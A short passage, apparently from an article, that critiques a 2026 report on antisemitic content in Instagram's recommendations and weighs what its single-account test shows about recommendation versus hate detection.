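The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), published in November by a US group that works on antisemitism, blames the change directly. Its researchers opened an Instagram account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. In less than an hour, antisemitic content filled nearly the whole feed. They give no counts, used only one account, and don't describe a comparison account that searched for, say, "cathedral", or a similar test from before 2025. The result reflects what Instagram recommends to someone who watches such videos more than how well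 its models detect hate.

The researchers describe one type of post that pairs a tutorial on raw milk with openly antisemitic pictures, which a model could catch. Other creators keep a video vague and leave the commenters to supply the hateful meaning, so a model that judged only the video could correctly find nothing hateful in it. When the researchers reported videos, Instagram quickly replied that the content did not break its rules. It is unclear from the reply whether a model or a person made the decision, or whether the rules had become looser.
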